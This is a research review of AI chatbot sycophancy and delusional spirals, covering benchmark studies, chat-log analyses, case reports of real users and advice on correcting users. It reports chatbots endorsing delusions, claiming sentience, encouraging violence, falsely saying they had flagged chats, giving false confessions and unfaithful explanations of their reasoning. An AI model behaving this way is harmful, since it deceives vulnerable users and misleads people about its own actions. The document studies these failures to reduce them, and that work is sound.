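Reasoning before the answer made little difference. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour fell by 2.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. Reasoning can help a model notice a mistake, but it can also lead the model to justify continuing. When a user described the chatbot as sentient, another model, Qwen 3.5, noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim sentience as a scientific fact, but then decided that the conversation was a poetic role-play and wrote as a being born of the user's love.

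Moore and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 on the same stretches of conversation with up to 400 earlier messages added before them. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the added messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 of them.

Each extra 100 messages went with about 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour and 4 points less discouragement of harm, even in a statistical model that accounted for how common each behaviour had been in the assistant's earlier replies. The researchers used this model to check whether a longer history does harm only because it contains more bad replies to imitate. They found no clear effect of length on sycophancy.

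### Accepted premises and "narrative debt"

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) let six models make their own mistakes instead of giving them another model's, as the prefill tests do. A simulated user talked with each model for 16 turns and became steadily more distressed, expressing thoughts of self-harm or of harming others in the last four turns. Each conversation had two versions, one in which the user also held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was sentient, and one in which the user was only distressed.

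OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, directed distressed users to help at least once during those last four turns in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of conversations with one. Yet when the researchers told the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models recognised it about equally often in both versions. The delusion evidently affected how the models responded to distress much more than their ability to detect it.

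The researchers suggest that a model builds up "narrative debt" each time it accepts a delusional premise without challenging it, which makes a later challenge harder. Longer runs of accepted premises correlated with fewer interventions in the delusional conversations (−0.44) and slightly more in the conversations without delusions (+0.26). Comforting the user correlated with fewer interventions in both versions, so comfort doesn't explain the difference.

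These correlations don't establish that accepting premises causes the later silence. A model that readily accepts premises may also be one that seldom intervenes, regardless of what it accepted earlier. Aquilina and colleagues present narrative debt as a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by giving one model several versions of the same history that differ only in how often the assistant had left a premise unchallenged.

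They also tried some simple remedies on the four open models that had performed badly. Having the model assess the user's distress first increased interventions overall but did not reduce how often it confirmed delusions. Confirmations did fall when the model first assessed whether the user was delusional and then recommended to itself how to reply. That remedy depends on an accurate assessment, though, and OLMo's missed 80% of the delusional messages.

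Having the model summarise the conversation before replying lowered the odds that it would intervene by 39%. Services that summarise old messages to save space might have a similar problem, although in this experiment the model could still read the full conversation alongside the summary.

### Why a longer history helped in one test and hurt in another

Nicholls and colleagues found that more history made GPT-5.2 safer, while Moore and colleagues found that it made GPT-5.4 less safe. These OpenAI models are closely related, so the different results probably have more to do with the history the researchers added than with the models.

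Without any history, some of Lee's messages could pass for philosophy or fiction, and GPT-5.2 sometimes treated them that way, offering to turn his mission as the simulation's administrator into a creative manifesto. The first 50 turns showed that he was unwell. In *DelusionEval*, the model could usually see a stretch of troubling conversation even without the extra messages, which came from earlier in the chat. Those messages may have revealed little more about the danger while giving the model more of an established pattern to continue.

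The two studies also cover conversations of different lengths. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came in the first 50 turns, and Claude's safety score fell from 2.79 at 50 turns to 2.47 at 116. Perhaps a good model becomes safer as a problem first becomes apparent, then less safe as the conversation continues, which would reconcile the results. But Claude's decline could be chance, and neither study followed one model from an empty chat to several hundred messages.

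The users' messages also differed. The researchers wrote Lee's messages to be clinically alarming, but real users can be much less explicit. In one *DelusionEval* transcript, the user wrote "Of course" and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded with a map of the multiverse.

Aquilina and colleagues found a split between models similar to the one in Lee's case. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B intervened more when the user was delusional, while three smaller models intervened less. But every conversation had 16 turns, so this result is about the subject of the conversation and can't show whether its length matters.

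These findings are not very reassuring about ordinary false theories. The safer models seemed to change course when a conversation contained signs of illness or danger. A user like Brooks, who wrote happily about numbers and encryption for three weeks, may produce a very long history with few of those signs.

### Warmth and pushback

Developers could train a model to challenge its users more, but it may then be too critical. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back and found in testing that users could find this excessive. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks is probably why Opus corrected course in 10% of the older chats, compared with 37% for Haiku. Similarly, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

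Warmth and safety don't always conflict. Among the five models that answered Lee, Claude Opus 4.5 was the warmest after the full history, scoring 2.80 out of 3, and also one of the two safest. GPT-4o was the least warm overall and one of the riskiest. In the study by Aquilina and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe and rarely confirmed delusions, but Haiku was more dismissive of users' emotions (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2).

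In those severe cases, the model clearly ought to challenge the user. But a more ordinary theory might be right, and a model that pushes back more often will sometimes take back praise that the user deserved. Yang and Jia counted both the wrong answers that models kept and the right ones that they retracted. A prefill test for sycophancy could also count both kinds of error by including chats in which the earlier praise was justified.

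## What sudden reversals do to users

Lee was an invented user, so he could not feel betrayed by Claude's apology or act on it. Some real people who have been through similar reversals gave their chat logs to researchers, and others told journalists what happened.

### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of them belonged to a support group for people who have been through delusional spirals. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

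The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as express suicidal thoughts or claim to be conscious. A language model then applied the codes to every message. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample, so the resulting rates are approximate.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

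None of the 28 codes covers a chatbot telling a user that a belief is false. The closest codes cover replies that discourage self-harm or violence. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The researchers don't report what users did after a reply that pushed back, so their results can't show whether late corrections work.

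Moore and colleagues could probably use the same logs to study the effects of corrections. They already calculated how often one behaviour follows another within three messages. For example, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had. If they also labelled corrections, they could check whether users endorsed their delusions less often in the three messages after a correction, and in the thousand after it. The comparison would be flawed because chatbots often correct themselves when a user is already having doubts, and those doubts might have grown anyway.

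In one log, the chatbot gave the user a reason to reject corrections. The user had come to believe in AI sentience and showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that counted against the idea. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress". A user who believes the truth is being suppressed may take a later correction as further evidence of suppression. Weeks of agreement can therefore strengthen a belief and also make a later correction less effective.

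### Why a chatbot may not stay corrected

The statistical model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* separates the effect of a chatbot's delusional messages on the user from their effect on the chatbot's own later messages. On average, earlier endorsements by the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half.

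The influence on the chatbot also lasted longer. The effect of a single endorsement on the chatbot halved after about two and a half of the chatbot's messages, while the effect on the user halved after less than one of the user's. But endorsements came so often that their effects accumulated.

These figures are correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot that has just corrected a user may drift back to what it said before, even if the user doesn't ask it to. The researchers say the effects of refusals and corrections still need to be studied.

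### Micky Small's two meetings

Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California who was using ChatGPT for her scripts in the spring of 2025 when it began telling her about her past lives. The chatbot named itself Solara, and Small was soon talking to it for more than ten hours a day. She repeatedly asked whether its claims were real, and each time it stood by them. It promised that she would meet her soulmate at a beach on April 27, just before sunset.

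Nobody came, and when Small asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the Solara voice. It told her that if it had led her to expect something in real life, "that's actually not true", and apologised. She sat in her car and sobbed. Then ChatGPT went back to the Solara voice and said that her soulmate wasn't ready.

Small went on believing for another four weeks. On May 24 she went to a Los Angeles bookstore, where ChatGPT had promised the meeting would be at exactly 3:14 p.m., and again waited alone. When she confronted ChatGPT, it replied, "I led you there twice." This time she did not return to the story. She reread her chats to find out how it had started and talked it through with her therapist.

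The April correction was clear, it came from the assistant that had made the promise, and an empty beach had just confirmed it. It still failed, probably because ChatGPT took it back almost at once. The equation by Ghosh and colleagues would predict this failure for a user whose belief remains above the tipping point when the flattery resumes. The correction also denied only that a meeting was going to happen, and did not address the past lives or whether the soulmate existed.

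What ended the belief in May is less clear. Small told CBS News, in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, that her spiral ended at the bookstore, as she watched the entrance. If so, the second failed meeting did more to end her belief than ChatGPT's admission, which came afterwards. Solara had explained away the first missed meeting, much as Dorothy Martin explained the missing saucers, but Small could not keep believing after a second.

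### Allan Brooks and a reader of his story

Brooks's belief was weakening before he consulted Gemini. According to Michigan Public, he began to doubt it when none of the authorities he had warned in Canada and the United States replied. By the time ChatGPT conceded, he may have had little belief left to dislodge, so his case can't show that a late correction by the same assistant works.

Brooks's case shows how painful the discovery can be. He told CBS News that he cried, screamed and "told the bot off". He also had suicidal thoughts and felt deep shame. Nolan (2025) reports in Fortune China that Brooks felt betrayed by the technology and feared that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. Much of this distress probably came from realising what he had done during those three weeks, so gentler wording might have reduced it but couldn't have prevented it.

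Nolan also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. So even after an assistant admits to one falsehood, its other statements about itself may be unreliable.

Another man gave up his belief without any correction from his chatbot. James, who asked journalists to use only his middle name, had become convinced that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI and kept the project secret from the company. Then he read about Brooks in *The New York Times* and, a few paragraphs in, realised that the same thing had happened to him.

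The article showed James that ChatGPT had drawn Brooks into a similar fantasy. It therefore worked like a withdrawal, even though Brooks's theory was about numbers and its failure wasn't direct evidence of whether ChatGPT was alive. The article was also independent of ChatGPT, unlike an admission from the chatbot. One case can't establish that other people's stories generally have this effect, and James may have had doubts he didn't mention.

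### Eugene Torres and the confession

Eugene Torres, an accountant, first used ChatGPT for office work. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that within a few weeks he came to believe he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut off contact with his family. Noticing that the chatbot was flattering him didn't protect him.

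If Torres's account is accurate, his chatbot reversed itself at least twice. Tom's Hardware, in *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities*, reports that less than a week into the episode, he saw a message urging him to get mental help. The message quickly disappeared, and ChatGPT blamed outside interference. This gave him a reason to suspect a filter, and the warning became part of ChatGPT's story instead of interrupting it.

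When Torres later confronted ChatGPT, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry," according to eWeek. It also claimed to have done the same to 12 other people, though it had no apparent way of knowing this. Torres reportedly believed this new story too.

If Torres believed the assistant's confession, it replaced one false belief with another. A researcher who asked him only whether he lived in a simulation might have recorded a successful correction. The new story also kept much of the old one's appeal, since in it Torres was still exceptional, now for exposing a dangerous machine. An assistant can flatter a user as effectively by exaggerating its own guilt as by praising his ideas.

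Kashmir Hill wrote the first report on Torres, in *The New York Times*. Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objected to its opening, which said that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality. Gruber thought Hill gave plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. If a delusion has another cause, such as drug use or an illness, it might continue even after the assistant withdraws everything it said.

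| Case | What reversed | What happened to the belief | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, April | ChatGPT apologised, then resumed the story | It lasted four more weeks | She badly wanted the story to be true |
| Small, May | ChatGPT admitted misleading her twice | It ended | The second meeting had failed |
| Brooks | Gemini, then ChatGPT | It ended | Nobody had answered his warnings |
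| Torres | ChatGPT confessed to manipulation | A new false belief reportedly replaced it | The confession contained new false claims |

These cases probably leave out both the easiest corrections and the complete failures, because they became public through people who contacted journalists or joined a support group. Someone who accepted a correction on the second day would have had little to report, and someone who was still convinced would have had no reason to join a group for people recovering from delusions.

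### When the company changes the model

Companies also reverse what their assistants say by replacing or adjusting the model, which can affect millions of users on the same day. Such a change is a late correction only if the assistant also tells users that the old model was wrong.

OpenAI withdrew its unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Small kept believing in her soulmate for most of the following month. Milton reports that Brooks's conversation about pi began on May 6, so his entire spiral came after the withdrawal. The restored version was evidently still agreeable enough to sustain both spirals.

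GPT-5, released that August, was a larger change. According to OpenAI, it reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users found it cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* cites a report that OpenAI did so partly because the model's potential harms were difficult to reduce. OpenAI also gave its newer models some of the warmth users had liked in GPT-4o.

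Researchers could use these dates as a natural experiment. A company could take users who had been discussing a false theory with GPT-4o and compare what they wrote about it before and after the change, with similar users who kept the older model as a control group. Users who chose to keep it would probably differ from the rest, so the fairest comparison would be among people whose access changed at different times for technical reasons. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and endorsed delusions, but their logs contain too few GPT-5 messages to compare the models.

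### Losing a companion

When users have reacted to model changes, it has more often been about their relationships with the AI than about theories. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, stopped the companions from taking part in erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode and found that users felt their companion was no longer the same, mourned the old one and thought less of the new one.

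People had similar reactions when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Semafor reported that some users were mourning. It interviewed four people with AI companions, including a 45-year-old single mother who considered herself married to hers. Roya News, in *Woman Shocked as Virtual Romance with "ChatGPT" Ends After Shutdown*, describes a woman who said goodbye to her companion Barry on the old model. She said he was "still here" and "still mine," and continued the relationship on a newer model.

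None of this shows that a correction failed. A person can grieve for a chatbot while knowing that it is software, just as a reader can grieve for a character in a novel. This grief is a reason to give users notice and time to adjust. Companies sometimes cite it as a reason to keep their models warm, but it has little bearing on whether an assistant should tell someone that a theory is false.

The two kinds of loss are harder to separate when the false belief is about the chatbot. All 19 users in the logs collected by Moore and colleagues treated the chatbot as sentient in some messages, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. If an assistant tells such a user that it is not conscious, it corrects a belief and ends a relationship in the same message.

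Some of these users feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot. They designed rituals and coded messages to carry its memory into new chats and to check that it was still the same. One user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations. A user like this might see a correction as a sign that the real companion had gone missing, and try to bring it back.

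In the most serious cases, users blamed the developer. One man believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first, then take revenge if he still wanted to. Tom's Hardware describes a man previously diagnosed with serious mental illness who believed OpenAI had killed a chatbot called Juliet and took his own life soon after.

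Cases like these are the strongest sign in the records that a sudden change can deepen a delusion. To users, the companion's disappearance seemed to confirm that it had been alive and that the company was hostile. But they had lost contact with something they believed was a person, without receiving an explanation or a correction. An assistant that stays in the conversation and explains the change might avoid some of this harm, although no study has tested that.

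People can also accept that a chatbot deceived them and remain attached to it. One participant told the chatbot that it was just an AI and might have lied without knowing, then decided to stay because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". A correction had apparently changed this user's beliefs, at least partly, but it had weakened the attachment much less, so the user would still be exposed to the chatbot's next story.

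### What therapists have learned about challenging delusions

Psychiatrists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* cites Arnold and Vakhrusheva (2016) for the view that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Their paper is about reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be pressing you to change your mind.

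Watts, Powell and Austin (1973) tried a gentler method on three patients with paranoid schizophrenia. They started with each patient's least firmly held beliefs and left the strongest until later. They asked patients to consider an alternative instead of demanding that they give up a belief, discussed the evidence for the belief more than the belief itself, and encouraged patients to voice their own objections to it. The patients' convictions weakened, though three patients are too few to show how well the method works in general.

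Milton and colleagues (1978) then compared this gradual method with direct confrontation in a small trial of patients with persistent delusions, and the gradual method did better. This is the closest clinical comparison to the choice an assistant faces, but a trial this small and old can't settle the question. The therapists also had not reinforced their patients' delusions beforehand, as the assistant had reinforced the user's beliefs.

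Modern cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis builds on the same idea. Therapist and patient treat the belief as one possible explanation of the patient's experiences and test it against others, usually over months. The average benefits are modest. Jauhar and colleagues (2014) pooled trials in schizophrenia and found that the therapy reduced delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations. In trials where assessors did not know who had received the therapy, the reduction was only 0.08.

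A more specialised therapy has done better. Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested it with 130 people who had persistent delusions that others meant to harm them. About half received a programme that helped them learn from experience that they were safe, and the rest had friendly conversation with a therapist for a similar amount of time. After six months, conviction in the delusions was 0.86 standard deviations lower in the programme group. Both groups had a sympathetic listener, so company alone can't explain the difference.

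These patients differ from many people in delusional spirals. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin says the cases his team examined showed clear delusional beliefs but not the hallucinations or disordered thoughts found in schizophrenia. Brooks gave up his theory soon after Gemini rejected it, so his belief doesn't fit the definition of a fixed belief very well. Direct contradiction may therefore work better on users like him than on patients with a long-standing illness.

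The clinical results also do not support continued agreement. A therapist who approaches a delusion gradually does not confirm it in the meantime. An assistant could likewise immediately stop endorsing a theory, then gradually discuss why the user finds it convincing.

A simulation offers some support for adjusting an assistant's replies as a conversation develops. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the posts of real Reddit users and had them talk to three models for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased among the simulated users based on people who had often posted about delusion-related experiences, but it increased much less when the models adapted each reply to the current level of that language. The simulated users were language models imitating a few posts, however, and the researchers tested how to slow an escalation, not how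 to reverse one that had lasted for weeks.

### The risks of correcting suddenly and of waiting

A sudden correction can hurt even when it is right. Nicholls and colleagues warn that the user may feel betrayed or even gaslit. Someone who has withdrawn from friends and family may also have only the assistant left to confide in. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after he learned the truth, and Small described panic and grief when her soulmate did not appear. Neither had reliable support from the chatbot at the time, and Small's returned to its old story within minutes.

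Waiting carries a different risk, because users act on what they believe. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through these episodes. Some had publicised their AI-assisted work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. They also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man (not the researcher of the same name), told CBS News that he spent six months building a therapeutic chatbot after ChatGPT convinced him he had found a new way to train AI. The chatbot kept failing his tests, and each time he asked whether the project was real, ChatGPT assured him it was.

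*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest collection of such accounts, 185 reports of harm submitted to a support group. Relatives, partners or others who knew the user wrote about half of them. Clinicians judged that 102 reports clearly described delusions.

| Outcome | Reports, out of 185 |
|---|---|
| Relationship breakdown | 61 |
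| Hospital admission | 39 |
| Job loss | 31 |
| Financial loss | 17 |

In the reports that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months. A correction in the first week would have come before most of that period, although some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. The researchers had no medical records to check the reports against, and they say their findings can't show causation.

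The chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 59 reports and challenged them in only 3. These counts don't show that chatbots almost never challenge delusions, or that challenging them prevents harm. People wrote in because something had gone wrong, so users whom a challenge had helped were unlikely to do so. Morrin and colleagues also warn that an event missing from a report may still have happened. And three cases are far too few to show what a challenge does.

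Four of the reports from other people described a death by suicide. The published results don't show whether an assistant had corrected any of the four people who died, or how long before the death. Researchers would need to know that sequence to compare the danger of correcting someone with the danger of leaving the belief in place. AI companies may have it in their logs, and Moore and colleagues have asked them to share anonymised records of such cases with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which no one reported harm.

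Current evidence suggests that delaying a correction is riskier for most users than making it suddenly. Each day of delay gives the user more time to call the authorities, make a payment or have another quarrel because of the belief, and leaves the assistant with more to retract. Learning that the belief is false is distressing, but waiting mostly postpones that distress, and can worsen it if the user has meanwhile done something like resign from a job. Someone already in crisis may be an exception. For that person, it could matter a great deal whether the assistant offers help before or after disputing the belief, but nobody has measured this.

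## How an assistant should word a late correction

Nobody has compared different ways to word a correction after an assistant has agreed with a user for weeks, so advice has to combine experiments from other settings with judgement. The companies that build assistants have also published rules that cover part of the problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to try to acknowledge a significant error immediately, then change course or ask the user how to proceed. The assistant should not change its position just to agree with the user, and it may not tell even white lies. When users ask for a critique, it should be a firm sounding board instead of "a sponge that doles out praise".

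For beliefs that have no basis, OpenAI asks the assistant to affirm what the user feels without affirming the belief. In one example, a user thinks television newscasters can read his thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant explains that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks about times when the newscasters mentioned nothing related to his thoughts. If the user is also distressed, the assistant suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. It doesn't flatly say in either reply that the belief is false.

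Those replies suit a user who has just raised the idea. If the assistant had spent three weeks agreeing that the newscasters could read his mind, he might take the same gentle question as further interest in the theory.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI has updated it twice since then, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, so the current rules may differ on this point.

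Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation. It also asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and to take ownership of its mistakes without self-flagellation. It forbids persuasion that exploits people's psychological weaknesses, even to convince them of something true, so Claude could not choose the wording of a correction only by how well it changes the user's belief.

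Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target, and Anthropic saw significant room for improvement in its own prefill tests.

### At once or in steps

The case for correcting a user gradually comes mostly from therapy, where a gradual approach to delusions did better than confrontation in one small trial. But speed matters too, because the user may be about to sign a lease or stop taking medication. A hesitant first correction can also fail completely, since people in the experiment by Wu and colleagues often misread which side an unsure AI was on.

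An assistant can get most of both benefits by saying in one message that the belief is wrong, then going through the user's reasons at a pace the user can manage.

The assistant may also need to repeat its correction. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had a robot make a mistake while guiding 319 people through a virtual office. The people then had to decide whether to trust the robot again in an emergency. An apology, a promise to do better and an extra reason to trust the robot could each restore trust if the robot offered them as people were deciding, but not right after the mistake.

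The robot was meant to get people to follow it, whereas a correction is meant to stop the user from relying on something the assistant said. Still, the result suggests that the assistant should restate a correction when the user next has to act on it. For example, if a user accepts a correction on Monday and asks on Friday for help with an email to investors that the error could affect, the assistant should mention the error again before drafting the email.

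### Contradicting, withdrawing or both

Ecker and colleagues got their best result when a correction both contradicted the claim and gave a reason to distrust its source. The odds calculation gives an even stronger reason to do both after an assistant has agreed with the user hundreds of times.

Honesty is another reason to withdraw the earlier praise. OpenAI says an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change what the user understands to be true. An assistant that switches from praise to criticism without mentioning the praise comes close to this, because the user may still believe the praise was a considered judgement.

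The main objection is that withdrawing praise may make the assistant less credible. The user is less likely to dismiss the rest of the correction if the assistant first points out an error the user can check, such as a cost missing from a budget, and then withdraws its praise. If the assistant has no evidence that the user's theory is false, it should withdraw its support without calling the theory false, since that claim would be another unsupported opinion.

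Research on people who publicly changed their minds also suggests that a correction should give reasons. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tested messages from Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops before coming to support them. A message in which he described his conversion persuaded people more than one in which he simply argued for the crops. The researchers attributed the difference to how strong his arguments seemed rather than to greater trust in him.

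An assistant shouldn't expect users to be impressed just because it changed its view. It should say which fact or argument counts against its earlier view. Unlike an assistant in a long chat, Lynas had not spent the previous three weeks persuading the same people of the opposite. He could also describe what had changed his mind, while an assistant often had the decisive information from the start. In that case it should say "you gave me this figure last week and I didn't use it", because "I've since realised" would be misleading.

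### Whether to apologise

Apologies seem to work better for some errors than for others. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had filed it knowingly to satisfy an important client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned her competence, but less when it concerned her integrity.

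Sycophancy looks a lot like satisfying an important client, and if the user sees it that way, an apology may do little for trust. The assistant also can't honestly deny what the chat shows. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. Denials were consistently the least effective, the other three worked about equally well, and none fully restored the robot's trustworthiness.

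Restoring trust can also conflict with telling the truth. In *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), a robot assistant in a driving simulation falsely warned people of police ahead so that they would slow down. No apology fully restored their trust, but a plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit the lie restored the most. Among people who learned of the lie from the apology, trust recovered best when the robot explained why it had lied.

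A company that judged corrections by how much users trusted the assistant afterwards might therefore train it to apologise vaguely. A better aim is for users to trust the assistant about as much as its record deserves.

One short apology seems right, because the assistant's replies contributed to the user's mistake and leaving that out would be cold. The assistant should say only what was wrong. A long apology shifts the conversation's focus to the assistant and may make the user feel obliged to comfort it.

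### Whether to explain why it agreed

Users often want to know why an assistant agreed with them for so long. Nicholls and colleagues think that acknowledging the assistant's part may make a correction credible. But "I agreed because I wanted to please you" is a claim about the model's internal workings, which the model may be unable to verify reliably.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two older models questions with a built-in bias, such as a user's guess at the answer, and asked them to explain their reasoning. The bias often changed the answer, but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers read for answers that followed the bias mentioned it. The models gave other reasons, many of them plausible.

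Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a similar gap in arithmetic when it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning to add. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be uncertain whether its introspective reports are accurate.

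Some direct evidence also counts against the usual confession. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models factual questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed such claims when the user made them, but far more often when the claims seemed to come from a credible outside source. The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim influenced the models about equally in both cases.

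The models didn't agree less when the user couldn't see the answer, as they should have if they were trying to please the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy largely comes from giving too much weight to claims in the conversation. They tested multiple-choice questions, so approval could still matter more when an assistant praises someone's life's work. Training on human approval could also have taught the models this habit, even if they aren't seeking approval when they answer.

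An assistant that confesses to flattery may therefore be confessing falsely. The user can easily prompt a false confession by asking "were you manipulating me?", because the question suggests an answer and the assistant tends to agree with suggestions. Eugene Torres's chatbot may have made one. A false confession can discredit things the assistant got right, and it gives anyone who later studies the chat a misleading account of what went wrong.

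The study by Barnes and colleagues suggests that a dramatic confession might work. If the only goal were to dislodge the belief, an assistant might do best to claim a bad motive it can't verify, but that would replace one unsupported statement with another.

The model that apologises may not have written the replies it is correcting. According to OpenAI's release notes, when the company retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. Since the autumn of 2025, OpenAI has also sent some sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user selected. A user who suspects that the model changed may therefore be right, and the assistant shouldn't deny it just to make the correction sound more personal.

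The assistant can explain much of its mistake by describing the chat, as in "I called this a breakthrough eleven times and never tested it". It can add that AI assistants often agree too readily with the people they talk to. If the user asks for more, the assistant can say that it doesn't know exactly why it gave those replies.

### Giving the user another explanation

A correction can be more effective if it includes a replacement explanation. When correcting a mathematical theory, the assistant might explain, for example, that the formula matched the data so well because the user and the assistant had adjusted it after each failure.

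The assistant has just spent weeks supplying explanations that sounded good, and it could easily invent another. A guess presented as fact could start a new false belief. If the assistant doesn't know why the user's phone keeps restarting, it should say so, then mention ordinary possibilities, such as a failing battery, without picking one.

An assistant can also comfort the user without endorsing the old belief. Anthropic gives the example of a person whose pet died of an illness that could have been caught earlier. Claude shouldn't tell the owner that nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time. An assistant could similarly tell a user that his theory is wrong and, if it's true, that his weeks of work show curiosity.

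### Asking the user to reconsider their own reasons

The correction should also address the user's own reasons for the belief. In *Inoculation and Counterexplanation* (1982), Anderson tested the remedy suggested after the firefighter experiments, which was to have people explain why the opposite might be true. Discredited beliefs persisted less when people did this.

Asking people to be fair reduces bias less than asking them to consider the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Students told to be as objective as possible still judged the evidence in a biased way. Other students were less biased when asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

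An assistant that asks a user for objections to his theory should ask for only a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways a past event could have turned out differently. Listing two made the actual outcome seem less inevitable, but struggling to list ten made it seem more inevitable. The study was about hindsight, but a user who can't think of ten objections might likewise decide that his theory must be strong. One good question is probably enough, such as "what would you expect to see if this were wrong?"

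One argument against asking questions at all is that an open question, such as "what makes you think so?", may lead a user who believes strangers are following him to give more reasons for believing it. OpenAI avoids this in its question about the newscasters by asking for times when the supposed pattern failed. If the user is frightened or hasn't slept, even that question can wait until someone is with him.

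The assistant should also accept that the user may not be persuaded. In another example in the Model Spec, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the approved reply states the scientific consensus without arguing. An assistant that has agreed with the user for weeks owes them more than a one-sentence correction, but repeating the same argument would turn the conversation into a contest. It can hold its position and refuse to help with anything that depends on the belief.

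### Staying in the conversation or handing over

A fresh conversation with Gemini helped Allan Brooks, but *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that Gemini could also reinforce the delusion when *New York Times* journalists tested it. A second assistant is most useful for a short answer to a neutral question, and less useful for continued discussion of the same theory.

The first assistant could write that question, describing the claim without saying whose it is or how anyone has reacted to it, and asking for the strongest reason to think it false. The user should turn off memory before asking it. An assistant that has been wrong for weeks might still slant the question, so the user should cut any praise from it.

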